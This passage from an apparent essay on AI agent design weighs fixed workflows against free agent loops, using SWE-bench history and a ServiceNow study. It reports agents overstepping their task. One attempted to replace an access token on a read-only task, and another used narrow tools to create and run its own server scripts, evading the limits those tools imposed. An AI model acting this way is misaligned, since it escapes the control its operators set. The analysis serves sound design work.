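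### Voting and repeatable inference

If an agent makes only occasional errors, a system can run it several times and take the most common answer. If the agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five runs is right 94 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers the figure to 32 percent. Voting has no effect on questions the agent always gets wrong.

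Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two good patches for the same fault seldom match, so coding systems usually generate several and select one. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a software repair system that does this with Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. With a budget of eight attempts, it solved 374 of the 500 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. According to the paper, the remaining failures came mainly from patches that were wrong in substance and from selecting the wrong candidate. The selector is an exit check, so the system has the usual limits of one, and it costs several times as much as a single run. The runs also must not have outside effects, because a refund agent that ran five times with live tools might pay the customer five times.

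Repeatable inference removes the causes of the variation that Atıl and colleagues found between supposedly identical runs. Mandl and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues on the numerical causes. They also cite two systems, LLM-42 and CoRun, that use verification and padding to counter the effects of batching and of the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Padding a batch to a fixed size can keep the order of additions the same regardless of which other requests arrive. If every such cause is removed, the same model gives bit-for-bit identical output for the same input, which helps developers reproduce a fault.

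Repeatable arithmetic doesn't make the model less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as a customer's choice of words. An agent's input also includes the results of its tools, which may contain the time of day or a new record number, so two runs on the same task can still diverge.

### Human approval and models that only advise

The most familiar alternative is to have a person approve each important action. The survey by Pan and colleagues shows how widely companies rely on people to check outputs, but not how many errors those people catch.

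Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how human review can lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play in partnership with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern expects people who supervise capable systems to lose their own skill and eventually introduce more errors than they correct. Chess may exaggerate the problem, because the program and the player have exactly the same goal, whereas a shop manager who reviews a refund can also notice that the agent has misunderstood what the shop wants.

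A related idea is to build AI that only gives advice. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who proposed "tool AI" in 2011 and used Google Maps as an example. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then displays its calculation, while the agent carries out the action. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues went further and proposed a "Scientist AI", a model trained to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but not to pursue goals. They suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

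Advice can still be dangerous. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of a plan may leave out a serious drawback or make the plan sound too attractive. Gwern adds that a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain its own planning processes, which may discover harmful strategies. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this through the way they train the model, but their paper is a research proposal that doesn't test a working system, so it can't show how much capability such a model would lose.

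### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools economically and in intelligence. The economic argument starts from the premise that people want results, as a driver wants to arrive and good directions are only a substitute. This is a good objection to AI that can only advise, but a fixed workflow also produces results. In the refund workflow, code pays the customer without waiting for anyone.

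The next premise, that a human step limits the speed of everything around it, is correct. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. So the better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. But a check in code may take only milliseconds, so for a fixed workflow the premise matters mainly for requests that the workflow doesn't cover and that go to staff.

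Gwern also expects competition to favour agents, because some companies and armies will use them and outperform the rest, but accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down. Widespread adoption would be weak evidence that agents are reliable, just as the popularity of workflows is weak evidence of their merit. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists as further reading, makes the opposite economic prediction.

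The argument about intelligence includes what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent should perform at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose not to act and so can do anything the tool can. By the same reasoning, an agent loop should never do worse than a fixed workflow, because it could choose the same steps. As Gwern states, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Real agents don't always meet this assumption. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the workflow beat the loop on 12 of 19 tasks with the same model and tools. The proof also concerns only the best an agent can do, and a larger set of possible actions is a drawback for someone worried about the worst it can do.

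Gwern's most persuasive premise is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to the nearest degree. Testing every degree takes about 1,000 measurements. If the laboratory uses each result to choose a next test that halves the remaining range, it needs only about ten. Gwern gives similar examples from clinical trials, which can stop early once the results are clear, and from Go, where AlphaGo became superhuman only after it played against itself.

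This premise counts against fixed control flow, because a system that can't choose its next step based on the last result wastes effort or fails. But the laboratory's halving rule is ordinary code, so adapting to results doesn't always require a model. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the system, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to train on, and these don't directly affect the outside world. A designer can let the model make these choices and still limit what the system may change.

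### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader historical argument. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, observes that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. He bases the lesson on four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
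2. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researcher.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which improve as computation increases.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, many researchers tried to encode how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later.

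The first observation describes fixed workflows well, since their developers write down how they think the task should be done. The second is arguably a reason to build one. A shop that recovers the cost of its workflow in three months may not mind if a better method appears in three years. Sutton would probably reply that building the workflow takes time away from more general methods. AgentX is an example of the third observation. Its engineers kept adding branches until they handed the branching decisions to the model.

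The lesson applies less to rules about what a system may do. A developer's belief about which record to read first concerns how to do the task, and a model may learn a better order. But the 30-day limit on refunds is the owner's decision, and a model can't discover it through search. The successes Sutton cites also depended on exact rules. Chess and Go programs search huge numbers of moves, but ordinary code determines which moves are legal and who has won. These programs are more like a free proposer with a perfect exit check than an unrestricted agent.

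His evidence also concerns systems' average or best performance. None of it, in any of the four fields, tests whether a general method makes fewer rare, serious mistakes than a restricted one.

### What happened to Agentless

Software repair offers a partial test of Sutton's prediction. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives a system a real bug report and the code of a Python project. The system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In 2024, most developers were building agents for this task, but Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, used a fixed pipeline:

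1. The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and names the most suspicious ones. A text-similarity search adds others.
2. The model sees an outline of those files and chooses classes and functions to examine.
3. It reads the full code of those parts and picks the places to edit.
4. It writes several candidate patches.
5. It writes tests that try to reproduce the fault. Code runs them on the original program and selects the best one, then uses it with the project's existing tests to rank the patches. The top patch is the answer.

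Xia and colleagues thought that agents of the time had three weaknesses. Their tools were easy to design or use badly, their long runs were hard to control and debug, and they often failed to discard misleading information, so one wrong step affected all the later ones. The Agentless pipeline solved 96 of the 300 problems (32 percent) in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, at a cost of $0.70 per problem. This was the best result of any open-source system, but the top score on the public leaderboard in August 2024 was 43 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI also tested GPT-4o with several open-source scaffolds on its new, human-checked set of 500 problems. Agentless did best, though OpenAI ran each scaffold only once.

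*PatchPilot* (2025) points out that the Agentless pipeline can't revise its diagnosis if every candidate patch fails the tests. This weakness matters more as models improve. An agent loop can read the failed test and look in another file. That may only confuse a weak model further, but a strong one can often use the information.

Simple agent loops later scored much higher. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the model Devstral-2 ran in a minimal loop and solved 49 percent of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on all five attempts. The table shows how scores on this benchmark changed.

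| Date | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best reported score | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best reported score | 80.9% |
| August 2026 | *Kozuchi Agent*, with a small open model and eight attempts | 74.8% |

These figures don't establish that free control flow caused the improvement, because the models and the software around them changed at the same time. A clean test would run each generation of models both in the pipeline and in a loop. Structure also remained useful in some settings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of Agentless to focus reinforcement learning on writing the patch. Kozuchi, which moves through explicit phases, brought a small model close to the best score of a year earlier.

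The later scores are also hard to trust. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting them. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84 percent.

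Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks, so the models had evidently seen those tasks before. A model that remembers the fix can score well without a good pipeline or a good search, so high scores are weak evidence for either design. The news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic motive for criticizing the benchmark, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores, but anyone can inspect the faulty tests.

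### A free agent for business software

Bechard and colleagues ran a more recent comparison in which every design used the same models. They work mainly for ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business operations. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, one of them ServiceNow's own. Typical tasks were creating a record, filtering a list and ordering an item.

One agent had ready-made tools, each for a particular operation. A second used a web browser. A third had only a terminal and a file system, and wrote its own requests to the platforms. In a later test, a fourth agent had no terminal, only a single tool that could send any request to a platform. The table shows success rates and costs per task.

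| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 37.1%, $0.11 |
| Browser | 72.2%, $3.29 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 68.9%, $0.69 |
| Terminal | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 77.5%, $0.09 |
| One general request tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 | Not tested | Not tested |

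One task was to order an iPad. The agent with ready-made tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent sent badly formatted requests and tried wrong addresses, then corrected both and placed the order.

Missing tools made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible for the first agent. But even on the 444 tasks that every agent could in principle complete, it succeeded 52 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 79 percent for the terminal agent. Many of the first agent's tools could set only some of a record's fields. The agent with one general tool did about as well as the terminal agent, so most of the terminal agent's advantage came from being able to send any request.

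Bechard and colleagues see this as support for Sutton, because a general interface beat a hand-built one. But all four agents chose their own steps, so the study doesn't test fixed workflows. The ready-made tools were also public ones, which the researchers deliberately left unchanged. In the particle physics experiment by Menzo and colleagues, tools built for the job raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 7 out of 10. Whether a restricted set of tools helps or causes many failures can therefore depend on whether it covers the task.

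The terminal agent could also improve with experience. When Sonnet 4.6 saved notes on what had worked, its success rate on ServiceNow rose from 73.6 to 77.0 percent and its cost per task fell by 44 percent. These notes provide some of the benefits of a written procedure without forcing the agent to follow one. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the researchers ran the tasks only once, in a fixed order.

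The terminal agent had more freedom and took a few more unwanted actions. On tasks that only required information, it tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for the agent with ready-made tools. One task was only to read an access token for a news feed, but with three of the four models the terminal agent tried to replace the token. A read-only account would have prevented this. The ready-made tools did not securely limit the other agent either. On 12 tasks, it used one of them to create a script on the server and run its own code. The study included no hostile input, and Bechard and colleagues don't claim that terminal agents are ready to run unsupervised.

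### Consistency across cases

An average success rate near 80 percent can hide how often an agent fails at a recurring job. Bechard and colleagues measured this on 33 types of ServiceNow task, with ten instances of each. Instances of one type require the same operation on different records and values, such as ordering a different laptop for each of ten customers. The table shows the terminal agent's results. The last column shows how many types the agent would have completed in full if every instance had the same independent chance of success.

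| Model | Instances completed | Types with all ten completed | Expected if every instance were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

With Opus 4.6, the agent completed 78.7 percent of instances, but it completed all ten instances for only 40.6 percent of task types. A manager who automated one of these task types would more often than not have to deal with some failures.

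The 40.6 percent score measures consistency across instances, whereas τ-bench's pass^k measures how much results vary when the same task is repeated. The agent attempted each instance only once, so even an agent that gave identical results on every run could get this score. Making inference repeatable wouldn't raise it, except by luck.

Bechard and colleagues repeated two parts of the experiment three times to estimate variation between runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on ServiceNow, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the type of agent. If the terminal agent had a 78.5 percent chance of success on every task, independent of the other tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points. This suggests that many tasks had the same outcome in each run, though three runs are too few to be sure.

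For every model except Sonnet, failures were heavily concentrated in certain types of task. The terminal agents completed all ten instances for 69.4 percent of catalogue-order types and 55.0 percent of form types, but for none of the types that required reading or calculating a displayed value. A developer could therefore give the agent the orders and send questions about charts elsewhere. This would restrict the agent by type of request, much as the refund workflow does when it sends unusual messages to staff.

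### Whether bounds cost more with better models

As models improve, some bounds seem to become a greater disadvantage, such as those that remove useful actions, while others become a smaller one. Bechard and colleagues repeated their experiment with two open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. With both, the terminal agent scored 23 points higher than the agent with ready-made tools, compared with 35 to 40 points higher with the frontier models. The relative gap changed little, because the restricted agent completed roughly half as many tasks as the terminal agent in nearly every case. The restriction lowered the better models' scores by more points mainly because those models could do more of the tasks that the tools didn't cover.

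When a bound requires a model to plan ahead, the resulting loss in performance can shrink as models improve. CaMeL, for example, reduced GPT-4.1's task completion by 40 points but GPT-5.5's by only 13. A stronger model can anticipate more of what the program will need, but no model can anticipate everything, so some of the loss will probably remain.

Structure that makes up for a model's weaknesses may stop helping as models improve. When Bechard and colleagues divided the work between a planner and an executor, Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 72.7 to 74.8 percent at a 43 percent higher cost, while Opus 4.6's rose only from 78.7 to 78.8 percent. The gain with Sonnet is small enough to be chance, but the pattern matches the researchers' explanation that Opus already planned well by itself.

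Limits on an agent's authority can become less useful as the agent improves. A rule against late refunds, for example, has no effect when the agent would have refused anyway. Suppose a weak agent proposes 100 late refunds a month, of which 95 are mistakes and 5 are exceptions the owner would have wanted, such as for a customer who was in hospital. A better agent might propose only 20, including the same 5 exceptions. The rule still blocks 5 good refunds, but it now prevents only 15 bad ones instead of 95. At some point the owner may do better to let the agent propose exceptions and have someone review them.

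### Whether better models reduce the need for predictability

A lower error rate reduces the need for predictability only if the agent's work stays the same. If a shop's agent handles 1,000 requests a month and gets 5 percent wrong in costly ways, it makes 50 costly mistakes. A better agent with a 1 percent error rate makes 200 if the shop gives it 20,000 requests. Companies may also use better agents for larger payments and longer jobs, where each mistake costs more.

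Human supervision is likely to decline as well. Gwern expects companies to remove people as AI improves, and those who remain to get worse at spotting errors. If so, mistakes will be rarer, but people will catch a smaller share of them. That would make human approval a weaker safeguard and automatic checks more valuable.

Some requirements don't depend on how often the agent is right. A bank may have to prove that each transfer followed a certain procedure, and a laboratory may need other scientists to be able to repeat its calculation. High average accuracy also offers limited protection against attackers.

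When work is easy to undo, the need for restrictions probably shrinks as models improve. A programmer who reviews an agent's patch in a private copy of the code loses little if one patch in a hundred is useless. With a better agent, there is less reason to prescribe how it searches for the bug.

Better models may also be harder to contain with a badly designed bound. The agent that created scripts on ServiceNow's server was apparently only trying to finish its tasks when it used its narrow tools to get around the limits they were meant to impose. A more capable agent would probably find such workarounds more often, so developers would have to enforce the limit through the account's permissions instead of relying on the list of tools.
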